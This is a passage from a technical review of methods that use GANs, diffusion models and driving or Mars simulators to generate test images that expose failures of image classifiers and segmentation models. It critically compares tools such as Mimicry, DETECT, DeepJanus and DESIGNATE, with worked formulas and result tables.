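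The curve's steady fall depends partly on how Le Coz and colleagues chose the dimensions. Accuracy fell steadily with distance when they measured distance using fewer style dimensions, such as 100, but not when they used most or all of them. A developer who wanted to rely on the curve would need to confirm it on images that played no part in that choice. Ignoring the other dimensions is also risky, because an image could be very strange in one of them and still count as close to the centre.

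They also filtered out the most distant images, where the generator's quality declined and there were too few images to measure accuracy well. This makes sense for drawing a clear curve, but it leaves no evidence about the classifier at those distances, so any limit of use should exclude them.

A more serious obstacle is that Le Coz and colleagues demonstrated the method only on generated images, whose style vectors they already knew. A digit scanned from a real form comes without one, so a program has to search for a style vector that reproduces the scan, a step called inversion. If the scan has a coffee stain that the generator can't reproduce, the closest match might be a clean digit near the centre. The program would then accept the stained scan, unless it also checked how closely the match resembled the scan.

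Shao, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models*, avoided inversion by building a generative model of the features that the classifier extracts, which a program can compute for any real image. Errors tended to occur where this model gave the features a low probability, and they used this to detect images on which a classifier was likely to fail.

The gradient ranking also requires the classifier's architecture and weights, which a company that buys a classifier may not have. The company could instead compare the style numbers of images the classifier gets right with those of images it gets wrong, which requires only the classifier's answers.

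Even if all this worked, a clerk couldn't look at a form and see that its digits lie at a latent distance of 12. Software could use the limit to filter digits automatically after the scan, but to identify in advance which forms or scanners to avoid, developers would have to relate the distance to something measurable on real scans, such as the contrast between ink and paper.

### Asking the generator for difficult images

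*Explaining an image classifier with a generative model conditioned by uncertainty* (Le Coz, Herbin and Adjed, 2024), a follow-up presented at a 2023 workshop, describes a generator that takes the classifier's confidence as an input. Confidence is measured by the *maximum softmax probability*, the highest of the classifier's scores. If the classifier scores an image 0.7 for 3, 0.2 for 8 and 0.1 for 5, its confidence is 0.7. A tester can then ask the generator directly for a 3 with confidence 0.7.

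They trained StyleGAN2 with the digit label and a confidence value as extra inputs. The discriminator received an image, a label and a confidence value, and classified the combination as real or generated. For a real image, the confidence value came from the classifier. For a generated image, it was the value given to the generator, and training never compared this with the classifier's actual confidence in that image.

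Le Coz and colleagues first tried the idea on points in a plane that form two interlocking half-circles, one for each class. The generator correctly put low-confidence points in the middle, where the classes mix. Requested and actual confidence were correlated but matched less closely at low values.

The MNIST test used a dataset in which a random half of the images were corrupted with blur and noise at five levels of severity. The classifier got 93.2% of validation images right, compared with 98.5% on clean MNIST. Images requested with a confidence of 1 mostly scored close to 1, but scores for images requested at 0.7 varied widely, and the link between requested and actual confidence was looser than for the half-circles. A tester would therefore have to run the classifier on every image to find the ones it was actually unsure about.

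The generator was more useful for seeing what makes a digit hard to classify. Le Coz and colleagues kept the random numbers fixed and lowered the requested confidence, so they could watch one digit become harder to classify. The main causes were noise, blur and changes in shape. The method seems to need only the classifier's scores, so a tester without access to the weights could use it.

But a search for low-confidence images will miss errors the classifier makes with high confidence, such as a wrong answer with a score of 0.99. Le Coz and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may be too high, so that a classifier with a confidence of 0.9 might be right only 80% of the time. They also don't separate images that are ambiguous to anyone, such as a scrawl halfway between 4 and 9, from clear images on which this classifier has low confidence. Developers can fix the second problem with better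 training, but no classifier can reliably identify a digit that could equally be a 4 or a 9.

### A reliability domain

These studies became part of Adrien Le Coz's doctoral research at Université Paris-Saclay on a *reliability domain* for image classifiers, meaning the conditions in which a model is trustworthy. This is close to the usability domain, although the usability domain also requires that people can check the conditions. Le Coz divides the work into three parts:

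- The qualitative part uses extreme generated examples to illustrate a classifier's limits and what causes it to fail.
- The quantitative part lets a classifier abstain when it is uncertain, and uses calibration to make its confidence more accurate.
- The semantic part uses models that handle both images and text to describe in words the images that a classifier is likely to get right or wrong.

The corner cases and the low-confidence digits fit the qualitative part. They can show a developer that noise or a deformed stroke causes errors, but not how much noise is acceptable on a real form. Abstention gives a program a rule to apply to each image after it is taken. Only the semantic part could give people a condition to check before they take the picture. The group moved towards it in *Efficient Exploration of Image Classifier Failures with Bayesian Optimization and Text-to-Image Models*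 (Le Coz, Ouertatani and colleagues, 2024), which replaced style numbers with attributes named in a text prompt.

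## Searching for inputs near a classifier's decision boundary

Le Coz and colleagues stopped each search when the correct digit's score fell to 0.50, because they wanted the mildest change that causes an error. Software engineers call this kind of search *boundary testing*. The tester looks for two nearly identical images, one that the classifier labels correctly and one that it doesn't. The classifier's decision boundary, where its answer changes from one class to another, lies between them.

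Boundary testing comes from ordinary software. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a function that adds two integers. Nobody can try every pair, but bugs are most likely at the edges of the allowed range. The tester tries five values for each integer, which are the smallest allowed, the largest, the nearest neighbour of each and one in between, for a total of 25 combinations. An image has hundreds or thousands of pixels, and a classifier's decision boundaries are not obvious, so the tester has to search for them.

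Random sampling, unlike a boundary search, can estimate how often a classifier fails. If a digit classifier misreads 20 of 1,000 randomly chosen scans, the tester can estimate that it will misread about 2% of similar scans. A boundary search might return 25 misread digits out of 25, because it keeps going until it finds them. Those digits show which small changes make the classifier misread a digit, but not how often such changes occur on real forms.

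### Earlier searches

Sinvad, a tool from 2020, searches with a variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks that compress an image into a short list of numbers and rebuild it. It adds a random amount to one of the numbers and uses the classifier's scores to guide the search towards an error. VAEs are easy to train, but their images of complex scenes tend to be poor.

In *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Dunn, Pouget and colleagues used BigGAN, a large GAN that makes photographs of 1,000 kinds of object. They altered the outputs of its first six layers, which control features such as an object's shape and position. To test the method, they trained classifiers with deliberate faults, such as telling castles from palaces by whether the sky is cloudy. They report that their search found such faults and existing methods did not.

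Mimicry, a tool built by Weißl and colleagues, aims for a particular wrong answer, whereas Sinvad accepts any. If a classifier scores an image 0.7 for 5 and 0.2 for 6, Mimicry searches toward the boundary between 5 and 6, because the classifier already treats those two digits as similar. Mimicry needs only the classifier's scores, not its weights.

### Mixing two images and halving the gap

*Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco, 2026) builds on Mimicry to compare two ways of moving through StyleGAN2's $\mathcal{W}$ space.

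In *latent mixing*, the program takes the latent code of an image that the classifier gets right, $w_c$, and the code of an image from a rival class, $w_r$. It then blends them:

$$w_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,w_c + \lambda\,w_r$$

The generator makes the original image when $\lambda = 0$ and the rival when $\lambda = 1$. The tester can also blend only some of the generator's layers. According to Weißl and colleagues, the first three layers of a StyleGAN2 code mostly control shape and perspective, the next four control texture and finer structure, and the last layers control colour.

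The program uses binary search to find the smallest $\lambda$ that changes the classifier's answer, halving the remaining range at each step. Suppose the original is a 3, the rival is an 8, and the answer changes at $\lambda = 0.4$, which the tester doesn't know.

| Step | $\lambda$ tried | Classifier's answer | The change lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 8 | 0 and 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.25 and 0.5 |
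| 3 | 0.375 | 3 | 0.375 and 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.4375 | 8 | 0.375 and 0.4375 |
| 5 | 0.40625 | 8 | 0.375 and 0.40625 |

Five images narrow the range to about 0.03, and the images at its ends, 0.375 and 0.40625, are the pair the tester wanted. Ten images narrow it to about 0.001, which would take about 1,000 images using evenly spaced values.

Halving the interval is reliable only if the classifier's output changes once within it. Suppose the output changes from 3 to 8 at 0.2, back to 3 at 0.3, and finally to 8 at 0.7. The first test, at 0.5, gives 3, so the program discards everything below 0.5 and never finds the error at 0.2.

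The misread image must also stay close to the original. Merabishvili and colleagues set limits on the pixel-by-pixel difference and on structural similarity (SSIM). SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure in small patches and equals 1 for identical images; their threshold was 0.95.

### Pulling an image towards the average

*Truncation* moves a latent code towards the average code, $\bar w$:

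$$w' = \bar w + \psi\,(w - \bar w)$$

If one number in the code is 6 and its average is 2, setting $\psi$ to 0.5 moves it to 4, and setting $\psi$ to 1 leaves it at 6. Lower values of $\psi$ give images that look more typical and usually more realistic, but also more alike. For example, a generator that sometimes draws a wildly slanted 7 will draw 7s that look more ordinary when $\psi$ is lower.

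Merabishvili and colleagues used truncation to clean up images before mixing them, either at a fixed level or adaptively. The adaptive version lowers $\psi$ for each image until the image passes the checks, which saves some images that the program would otherwise discard.

They also tried truncation without mixing, in a *first-flip* search that starts at $\psi = 1$, lowers $\psi$ in steps and stops as soon as the classifier's answer changes. It is surprising that this works, because lowering $\psi$ makes a digit more typical, which should make it easier to classify. In one MNIST case, people rejected the original image as a poor example of its digit, although the classifier gave the expected answer. At $\psi = 0.55$, people accepted the image but the classifier got it wrong. A possible explanation is that the average covers all ten digits, so lowering $\psi$ also pulls an image away from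 its own class.

First-flip is simple to run because the tester doesn't have to choose a rival class or the layers to blend. But it locates the change only to the nearest step, which was 0.05 or 0.1.

### What the two searches found

Merabishvili and colleagues tested classifiers for three sets of small images: MNIST digits, Fashion-MNIST pictures of clothing, and CIFAR-10 colour photographs of animals and vehicles. For each setting they collected 25 images on which the classifier's predicted class had changed. Two people then looked at each image beside its intended class and decided whether it was a valid example of that class.

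The measure of diversity is LPIPS, which compares two images by the features a neural network extracts from them. A higher average LPIPS means the accepted images differ more from each other. In the table, a seed is one random starting code, and a valid failure is a misclassified image that people accepted. For mixing at a fixed $\psi$, the table gives the level with the most valid failures per seed.

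| Images | Search | Seeds used | Valid, out of 25 | Diversity | Valid failures per 100 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Mixing, no truncation | 504 | 11 | 0.194 | 2.2 |
| MNIST | Mixing, $\psi$ = 0.6 | 455 | 20 | 0.152 | 4.4 |
| MNIST | Mixing, adaptive | 161 | 15 | 0.252 | 9.3 |
| MNIST | First-flip | 499 | 19 | 0.156 | 3.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Mixing, no truncation | 431 | 23 | 0.240 | 5.3 |
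| Fashion-MNIST | Mixing, $\psi$ = 0.6 | 392 | 24 | 0.166 | 6.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Mixing, adaptive | 169 | 22 | 0.214 | 13.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | First-flip | 93 | 25 | 0.227 | 26.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Mixing, no truncation | 275 | 13 | 0.424 | 4.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Mixing, $\psi$ = 0.5 | 118 | 16 | 0.338 | 13.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Mixing, adaptive | 255 | 13 | 0.421 | 5.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | First-flip | 266 | 16 | 0.386 | 6.0 |

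Moderate truncation clearly helped on MNIST, where the number of valid images rose from 11 to 20. On CIFAR-10 the gain was only three images, which could easily be chance, and on Fashion-MNIST nearly all the images were valid even without truncation. Truncation at a fixed $\psi$ reduced diversity on all three sets, so Merabishvili and colleagues did not set $\psi$ below 0.5. A tester who truncates heavily will find worrying failures on ordinary-looking images but miss failures on unusual ones.

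Neither search is better overall. Merabishvili and colleagues conclude in their abstract that mixing finds more faults, and later that first-flip is more efficient. In their counts, the best mixing setting found over twice as many valid failures per seed as first-flip on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but first-flip found twice as many on Fashion-MNIST. The comparison favors mixing, because its result is the best of seven settings, while first-flip had only one.

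They recommend the adaptive version as requiring the least human effort because it uses few seeds. But a computer processes the seeds, and people look only at the 25 resulting images. On MNIST, people had to check 1.7 images for each valid one with adaptive truncation and 1.25 with $\psi$ fixed at 0.6. If people's time costs more than computing time, the fixed setting is better.

### Naming the feature that changes the answer

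Mixing a 3 with an 8 can change its shape, thickness and slant together, so the tester learns that the classifier fails but not which change was responsible. Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026), in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, present a tool called DETECT that changes one feature at a time. Like Le Coz and colleagues, they use gradients to choose numbers in StyleGAN2's style space. They also automated the next step, deciding what each number changes:

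1. DETECT generates an image and uses gradients to pick the style numbers that most affect the classifier's score.
2. It changes each of these numbers separately, in the direction that should lower the score, and keeps those that have a large effect.
3. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, compares the images before and after the change. It judges whether the feature that the classifier is meant to recognise has changed.
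4. If the feature has changed, DETECT adjusts the number further to find the decision boundary.
5. If it hasn't, DETECT records the style number as a *spurious feature*, one that affects the answer but shouldn't.

For a change from image $x$ to image $x'$, the effect counts as large in the tests for spurious features if

$$|F(x') - F(x)| > 0.4\,|F(x)|$$

where $F$ is the classifier's raw score for the class, before conversion to a probability. A fall from 5 to 2.5 counts, because the change of 2.5 is greater than 2.

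Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that detects whether a person is wearing glasses. Its answer should change when the glasses are removed, but not when the person's eyebrows or skin colour change. Yet changing these features lowered the classifier's confidence on some faces and made it give the wrong answer on others. The tester can then investigate the feature that had this effect, for example by photographing real people who differ in it.

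The most useful result came from comparing two glasses classifiers, a ResNet50 and a SWAG vision transformer. All of the ResNet50's layers were trained on the task, but only the last layers of SWAG were. Chen and colleagues chose SWAG because of its reputation for resisting spurious features. The two had nearly the same test accuracy, 99.7% for ResNet50 and 99.2% for SWAG. But of the style numbers that strongly affected the answer, 65% changed the glasses themselves for ResNet50, compared with only 41% for SWAG. ResNet50's spurious features included eyebrow height and clothing, while SWAG's included face width, lighting and exposure.

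If a classifier fails in poor lighting, its developers can set a minimum light level for its use. But if it fails for people with some skin colours, the developers should repair it, because telling those people not to use it would be unacceptable.

Chen and colleagues tried to repair the ResNet50 by retraining its last layer on a mixture of 80% original photographs and 20% generated images. Accuracy on ordinary test photographs stayed at 99.7%, and accuracy on generated images near the boundary rose from 93.5% to 100%. Those generated test images came from the same generator as the ones used for retraining, and the same vision-language model labelled them, so the improvement may not carry over to real faces.

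They also compared a simplified DETECT, without the vision-language model, with Mimicry. On glasses, DETECT took 1.3 seconds per image, compared with 97 for Mimicry, and ended much closer to the decision boundary. The 1.3 seconds may not include selecting the style numbers, which took nearly six seconds in a separate test, but DETECT would still be far faster. On a car detector, Mimicry got closer to the boundary, and on dog breeds there was no clear winner. Some classifiers may fail only when several features change together.

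### When the image itself is ambiguous

Finding an image at a digit classifier's decision boundary is not evidence of a fault, because even a perfect classifier has to switch from answering 3 to answering 8 somewhere. The tester has to show that the boundary is in the wrong place, but people may find the images near it hard to classify too.

In the example above, the classifier's output changed from 3 to 8 at $\lambda = 0.4$. If people still see a 3 until 0.6, every image between 0.4 and 0.6 is a real error. But if people see an 8 from 0.3 onwards, the test wrongly counts the classifier's correct output at 0.41 as an error. It also misses the real errors between 0.3 and 0.4, where the classifier still outputs 3 and the test marks it correct. People may also disagree with each other over some range of $\lambda$, and it is reasonable for a classifier to give 3 and 8 about equal scores there.

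In the MNIST test without truncation, people rejected as invalid 14 of the 25 images that the classifier had supposedly got wrong. The true number of invalid images may be higher, because asking someone whether a blurred digit is a valid 3 makes them more likely to see a 3.

Riccio and Tonella asked a more neutral question in their study of five test generators. Two people looked at each image and chose which of the ten digits it showed or answered that it wasn't a digit. They had fewer choices for photographs of everyday objects. The table gives the results for Sinvad and for Dunn and colleagues' method, which used GANs in all three tasks. The last column is the share of valid images that kept their intended label.

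| Images | Method | Valid | Kept their label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Sinvad | 100% | 58% |
| MNIST digits | Dunn and colleagues | 99% | 54% |
| House numbers | Sinvad | 90% | 9% |
| House numbers | Dunn and colleagues | 81% | 46% |
| Photographs of pizza | Sinvad | 60% | 83% |
| Photographs of pizza | Dunn and colleagues | 100% | 100% |

Sinvad's house numbers are the worst case. They looked like real house numbers, but most had become a different digit. The percentages also leave out images whose validity the two people disagreed on. These made up about a quarter of Sinvad's house numbers and are likely to include many of the ambiguous ones. Only about six of 100 supposed failures were clear images that still showed the intended digit.

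Riccio and Tonella suggest that Sinvad did badly because it lets latent values go outside the range seen in training, which Dunn and colleagues prevent. But Dunn and colleagues' method still lost the label on about half the digits, so keeping to that range is not enough. In their earlier experiments, about 80% of images had kept their label. The perfect score on pizza comes from only 20 images, and pizza is hard to turn into another food by accident.

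Dunn and colleagues partly answer the objection by counting an error only if the wrong class outscores every other class by a set margin, which excludes cases where the top two classes score almost equally. But the search then has to change the image more, which makes the correct label more likely to change too. DETECT avoids much of this problem when it alters an irrelevant feature, because thickening a person's eyebrows doesn't make it less clear whether they are wearing glasses. It still depends on the generator changing only the eyebrows, and even the style space doesn't separate features perfectly.

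### Does a better generator keep more labels?

Maryam and colleagues tested whether the choice of generator makes a difference, using the same search with a VAE, a GAN and Stable Diffusion. For each image $x$, the search tried to reduce

$$\text{fitness}(x) = \sigma_{\text{expected}}(x) - \max_{i \neq \text{expected}} \sigma_i(x)$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the classifier's score for class $i$. An image with scores of 0.5 for the expected class and 0.4 for the next has a fitness of 0.1, and a negative value means that the classifier has made an error. At each round, the search kept the ten best of 25 latent codes, combined and altered them to make new ones, and stopped at the first error or after 250 rounds. It kept all values within the range seen for that generator.

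The table gives the number of usable failures from 100 starting images at the larger of two step sizes. A failure is usable if the assessors found the image valid and it kept its label.

| Images | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 36 | 42 | 12 |
| House numbers | 8 | 15 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 5 | 37 |
| Teddy bears | 9 | 23 | 46 |
| Pizza | 15 | 44 | 63 |

The GAN did best on digits and the diffusion model on photographs. In their introduction, Maryam and colleagues put the diffusion model's advantage at up to 80%, but on CIFAR-10 it made over seven times as many usable failures as the GAN. Part of the diffusion model's advantage may be due to its training rather than its design. Stable Diffusion had already been trained on a huge collection of other images, and for the photographs of teddy bears and pizza the researchers tuned it on each class separately,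 whereas the GAN covered 1,000 classes.

*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) continues this work with a new diffusion-based search, using Mimicry and the tool by Maryam and colleagues as baselines.

The diffusion model is much slower than the GAN: on CIFAR-10, the reported times imply about 11 minutes of image generation per failure, compared with about one second. But only 5 of the 69 supposed failures from the GAN's search were usable, so people had to check about 14 images for each one worth keeping, compared with between two and three for the diffusion model.

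## Combining a simulator with a GAN to test segmentation

Attaoui and colleagues avoid some of this checking by starting from the labels. Their method, DESIGNATE, uses Pix2PixHD to turn a driving simulator's label maps into realistic images, and a genetic algorithm to search for varied scenes on which a segmentation model does badly.

A simulator could test segmentation without a GAN, since it generates its own images and has a correct label for every pixel. But its images don't look like photographs. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026) describes two ways in which such differences can make test results misleading. A simulator that is easier than the real world hides failures and gives false confidence. A simulator can also cause failures that would never happen on a road, which engineers then waste time investigating.

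*NeuralSRender* (2026) gives an idea of how much the look of the images matters. A segmentation network trained only on images from CARLA, another driving simulator, reached an mIoU of 32.4% on real street photographs. When a diffusion model made the same CARLA scenes more realistic before training, the network reached 40.8%.

### From a suburb to a European street

Attaoui and colleagues used AirSim, Microsoft's open-source simulator, whose streets resemble American residential areas. The search controls only the position and direction of the car carrying the camera. For each combination, AirSim returns a picture and a label map, and Pix2PixHD receives only the map.

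The original pix2pix becomes unstable when trained on images larger than 256 by 256 pixels. *High-Resolution UAV Image Generation for Sorghum Panicle Detection* (2022) explains that Pix2PixHD avoids this by using two generators. The first learns to make small images, and the two then train together to make large, detailed ones. Discriminators work at different resolutions, so that one evaluates the overall layout and another the fine detail.

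Attaoui and colleagues tested DeepLabV3, a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes, which pairs street photographs from 50 European cities with label maps. They trained Pix2PixHD on the same pairs, so it makes AirSim's suburbs look like a European city.

A label map has no colours, shadows or weather. If a tester changed the time of day to dusk in AirSim, the map would stay the same, and so would the image Pix2PixHD generates from it.

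### Scoring one image

DESIGNATE gives each image two scores and tries to make both as low as possible. The first measures how well the segmentation model did:

$$F_{accuracy}(i) = \begin{cases} 2 & \text{if image } i \text{ is not relevant} \\ IoU_{car}(i) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An IoU can't exceed 1, so a score of 2 puts an irrelevant image behind all the others. To be relevant, an image must meet three conditions:

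- Cars cover more than 0 but less than 0.4 of the image. This excludes empty streets and close-ups of another car's door.
- The camera car is on the road.
- The model's IoU on the translated image is no more than 0.1 below its IoU on AirSim's own picture of the scene.

The formula in the paper reverses the first condition and would reject exactly the images that the text accepts. A follow-up by Attaoui and Pastore (2025), *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth*, correctly states the corresponding rule for Mars images, which rejects any that are at least 70% sky.

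Suppose cars cover 0.12 of a translated image and the camera car is on the road. The model's car IoU is 0.30 on this image and 0.35 on AirSim's picture. The difference is only 0.05, so the image is relevant and its first score is 0.30.

The second score measures how similar the image is to those already in an archive:

$$F_{similarity}(i) = \begin{cases} 2 & \text{if } d(i) < T \\ \dfrac{1}{1+d(i)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

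Here $d(i)$ is the distance to the closest archived image. DESIGNATE compares features extracted by ResNet50, a general image-recognition network, rather than pixels, because turning the camera slightly moves every pixel but shows the same situation.

Attaoui and colleagues say they set the threshold $T$ to the median distance between 1,000 random images. They list a value of 18, but random street images had a median distance of 11 in their results, so this example uses 11. If the closest archived image is at a distance of 14, the candidate's second score is 1/15, or 0.067.

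The program then decides whether to archive the image:

1. It discards the image if it is irrelevant.
2. It adds the image if its distance from the closest archived image is at least $T$.
3. If the distance is smaller, it compares the two images and keeps the one with the lower IoU.

The candidate enters the archive because 14 is more than 11. Suppose the search later turns the camera a little and gets an image at a distance of 6 from the candidate. The new image replaces the candidate if the model's IoU on it is 0.22, but the program discards the new image if the IoU is 0.40.

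Under the second rule, an image enters the archive if it is different enough from the rest, even if the model segments it well, for example with an IoU of 0.95.

### Choosing the next scenes

The genetic algorithm, NSGA-II, has to compare images that have two scores each. It says that one image *dominates* another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on one. Take the candidate and two other images:

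| Image | IoU | Distance | Similarity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | 0.30 | 14 | 0.067 |
| B | 0.50 | 19 | 0.050 |
| C | 0.60 | 12 | 0.077 |

The candidate dominates C. Neither the candidate nor B dominates the other, because B is more unusual but the model did worse on the candidate, so they share first rank. Among images of equal rank, NSGA-II gives priority to those whose scores are far from those of other images.

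A run of DESIGNATE goes as follows:

1. The program makes five random groups of 12 scenes and keeps the group containing the scene with the lowest IoU.
2. It picks high-ranking scenes as parents, mixes their camera positions and directions, and sometimes changes the results slightly.
3. It generates and scores the new images, then updates the archive.
4. It ranks the old and new scenes together, keeps the best 12, and returns to step 2 until it has done 100 generations.

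That makes about 1,200 images. Attaoui and colleagues repeated each run ten times.

### DeepJanus and the frontier

DESIGNATE's archive comes from an earlier tool, DeepJanus. *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) introduces DeepJanus, which finds pairs of inputs on either side of a boundary, and calls the set of these pairs the *frontier of behaviours*. DeepJanus also uses NSGA-II, but it changes a model of the input, such as the curves of a digit or the bends of a road, rather than a generator's latent code.

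One of its two scores rewards pairs whose members are close to each other but far from the archived pairs. The other measures how near a pair is to the frontier. For digits, each image's margin is the correct digit's lead over the highest-rated other digit. If the margins are 0.4 and 0.05, their product is 0.02. If the second margin falls to −0.05, the classifier has misread that image. The product is then negative, and the pair receives the best possible score of −1.

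Riccio and Tonella then asked whether the failures lay inside the *validity domain*, the inputs the system is supposed to handle. They trained two lane-keeping networks in a driving simulator, one on a single wavy road and the other on more varied roads. The better network left its lane almost only on roads that broke American design guidelines, which require bends to have a radius of at least 47 feet at 15 miles per hour. The worse network also failed on many acceptable roads. A limit in feet and miles per hour is close to what a usability domain needs, because a road engineer can check it.

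### Results on streets and on Mars

Attaoui and colleagues also tested a DeepLabV3 model they had trained to recognise rocks, sand, soil and bedrock on Mars, as part of a project with the European Space Agency. For the test, they built their own simulator and trained Pix2PixHD on AI4MARS, a set of labelled photographs of the Martian surface. On real photographs, the street model had an average car IoU of 71% and the Mars model had an average mIoU of 49%.

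The table gives the median score of the images each method produced. A low score means the segmentation model did badly. Variety is the median feature distance between images.

| Method | Streets: car IoU | Streets: variety | Mars: mIoU | Mars: variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DESIGNATE | 0.77 | 15.0 | 0.49 | 14.8 |
| DESIGNATE, accuracy score only | 0.67 | 12.8 | 0.54 | 10.6 |
| DESIGNATE without the GAN | 0.84 | 12.9 | 0.32 | 16.8 |
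| Random scenes with the GAN | 0.85 | 11.0 | 0.64 | 11.4 |
| DeepJanus | 0.74 | 13.2 | 0.48 | 12.8 |
| DeepJanus with the GAN | 0.87 | 12.1 | 0.60 | 9.5 |
| TACTIC | 0.82 | 10.1 | – | – |

The search clearly beat random sampling in both places. The model found no car pixels in a quarter of DESIGNATE's street images, but its IoU was at least 0.91 on another quarter, so a tester who wants only failures still has to pick them out of the archive.

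Removing the GAN had opposite effects on the median score in the two settings. For street images, it raised the median from 0.77 to 0.84, which suggests that the GAN helps to find failures. For Mars images, it lowered the median to 0.32 and increased variety. Attaoui and colleagues attribute this to their crude Mars simulator, whose images look so unlike photographs that the model fails on them. If they are right, the lower scores don't mean that the Mars images made without the GAN are better tests.

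DeepJanus had a slightly lower median than DESIGNATE on streets but a higher average, 0.68 against 0.54. Most of its failures involved distant cars only a few pixels in size. Attaoui and colleagues consider these unimportant, because a car that far away is unlikely to affect what the driver does next. With the GAN, DeepJanus's median rose to 0.87, which they suggest happened because Pix2PixHD made the distant cars disappear. This explanation is incomplete, because a car missing from the image is still in the label map and should lower the score. If distant cars do disappear, a tester can't use these images to find how far away a car can be before the model misses it.

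### Rain without cars

Attaoui and colleagues compared DESIGNATE with TACTIC, which searches for harmful weather styles. They applied TACTIC to 220 Cityscapes photographs in five kinds of weather. The median car IoU was 0.80 in sunshine, 0.90 at night and 0.80 in snow at night. It was only 0.10 in rain and in daytime snow, but the generator had erased the cars from those images, so the low scores are not evidence against the segmentation model.

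TACTIC's overall median of 0.82 seems to exclude these images. They made up two fifths of the total and none scored above 0.36, so if they were included, three quarters of the overall scores could not be at least 0.75, as reported. Lane markings could have disappeared in the same way in TACTIC's original steering tests.

### What the relevance filter removes

DESIGNATE's third condition for relevance is meant to catch such errors. The model was trained on Cityscapes photographs, so it should do better on a realistic image than on a simulator picture. If it does much worse, the translation may have lost a car. To decide how much worse is too much, Attaoui and colleagues compared the model's IoU on the two versions of 1,000 random scenes, sorted the scenes by the difference, and looked for the point beyond which the images no longer matched their label maps.

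The filter uses only the difference between the two IoUs, so it can make mistakes in both directions. These are invented cases:

| Is the car visible in the translated image? | IoU on AirSim's picture | IoU on the translated image | Filter's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.80 | 0.05 | Correctly rejects a bad image |
| Yes | 0.80 | 0.05 | Wrongly rejects a real failure |
| No | 0.05 | 0.00 | Wrongly keeps a bad image |
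| Yes | 0.05 | 0.00 | Correctly keeps a real failure |

The second case is more serious. The model might find a car easily in AirSim's plain colours but miss it against a realistic wall of dark brick. The simulator has then made the scene too easy, which creates false confidence in the model. A tester would add a GAN partly to expose such failures, but the filter discards them. DESIGNATE can therefore remove false alarms caused by the simulator's graphics, but it can find few of the failures those graphics hide.

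The third case may be common. An image with an IoU of zero can pass the filter only if the model also scored 0.1 or less on AirSim's picture. A quarter of DESIGNATE's street images had an IoU of zero. Yet the version without the GAN searched directly for AirSim pictures with low scores, and only about one in 20 of its pictures scored below 0.21. Either that search worked poorly or the filter was looser in practice than its formula. People could find out by checking whether the cars are there in the zero-scoring images.

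### Retraining on the difficult scenes

Attaoui and colleagues argue that the filter works because DESIGNATE's images make good training data. They added up to 900 images from each method to the original training set, trained the model for another 100 passes through the data, and tested it on real photographs. The two "none" rows are controls.

| Images added | Streets: median car IoU | Streets: average | Mars: median mIoU | Mars: average |
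|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, original model | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| None, longer training | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Random scenes with the GAN | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| TACTIC | 0.84 | 0.74 | – | – |
| DESIGNATE without the GAN | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| DeepJanus | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| DeepJanus with the GAN | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| DESIGNATE | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

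The reported gain of eight percentage points for streets is in the median, and longer training alone accounts for two of the eight. The improvement was largest on the photographs where the model had done worst. Before retraining, it found no car pixels in at least 5% of photographs. Afterwards, 95% of photographs had an IoU of 0.34 or more.

On Mars, the model improved on difficult photographs but got worse on easy ones. The score that separates the best quarter of photographs from the rest fell from 0.77 to 0.69. Longer training alone lowered it further, to 0.63, so the generated images weren't the cause.

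These results are stronger evidence than the test scores because they come from real photographs. They support using DESIGNATE's search and GAN together, but they don't fully support the paper's advice to add a GAN whenever a search drives a simulator, since DeepJanus did no better with the GAN than without it. Retraining also can't show that a particular failure is real, because a training set can improve the model even if cars are missing from some of its images. In a test report, each of those images would be a false alarm.

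### When the simulator has no labels

Many simulators can't supply label maps, including PANGU, which the European Space Agency uses to draw planets and asteroids. For such cases, Attaoui and Pastore developed ORBIT, which uses CycleGAN to translate the simulator's picture directly and replaces the accuracy score with one that needs no labels.

Their best replacement was a metamorphic relation. The program mirrors the image and runs the model on both versions. A rock on the left of the original should appear on the right of the mirrored image, so the program mirrors the original's prediction and computes its mIoU with the mirrored image's prediction. A low value means that at least one prediction is wrong, but as in other metamorphic tests, a high value doesn't prove that both are right.

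To check the method against true labels, Attaoui and Pastore first ran it with Pix2PixHD on the Mars model. The images the method found had a median mIoU of 0.44, compared with 0.50 for DESIGNATE and 0.64 for random scenes. They couldn't repeat this check with CycleGAN, because its images might not match the simulator's scene. For example, the search might turn the rover towards a small rock that CycleGAN leaves out.

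### From bad scenes to conditions

For each scene in the archive, DESIGNATE stores the image, the label map and the simulator settings. A tester might learn that the street model fails with the camera car at x = 112, y = −40, facing 75° from north. These settings are enough to reproduce the failure, but they apply only to AirSim's map.

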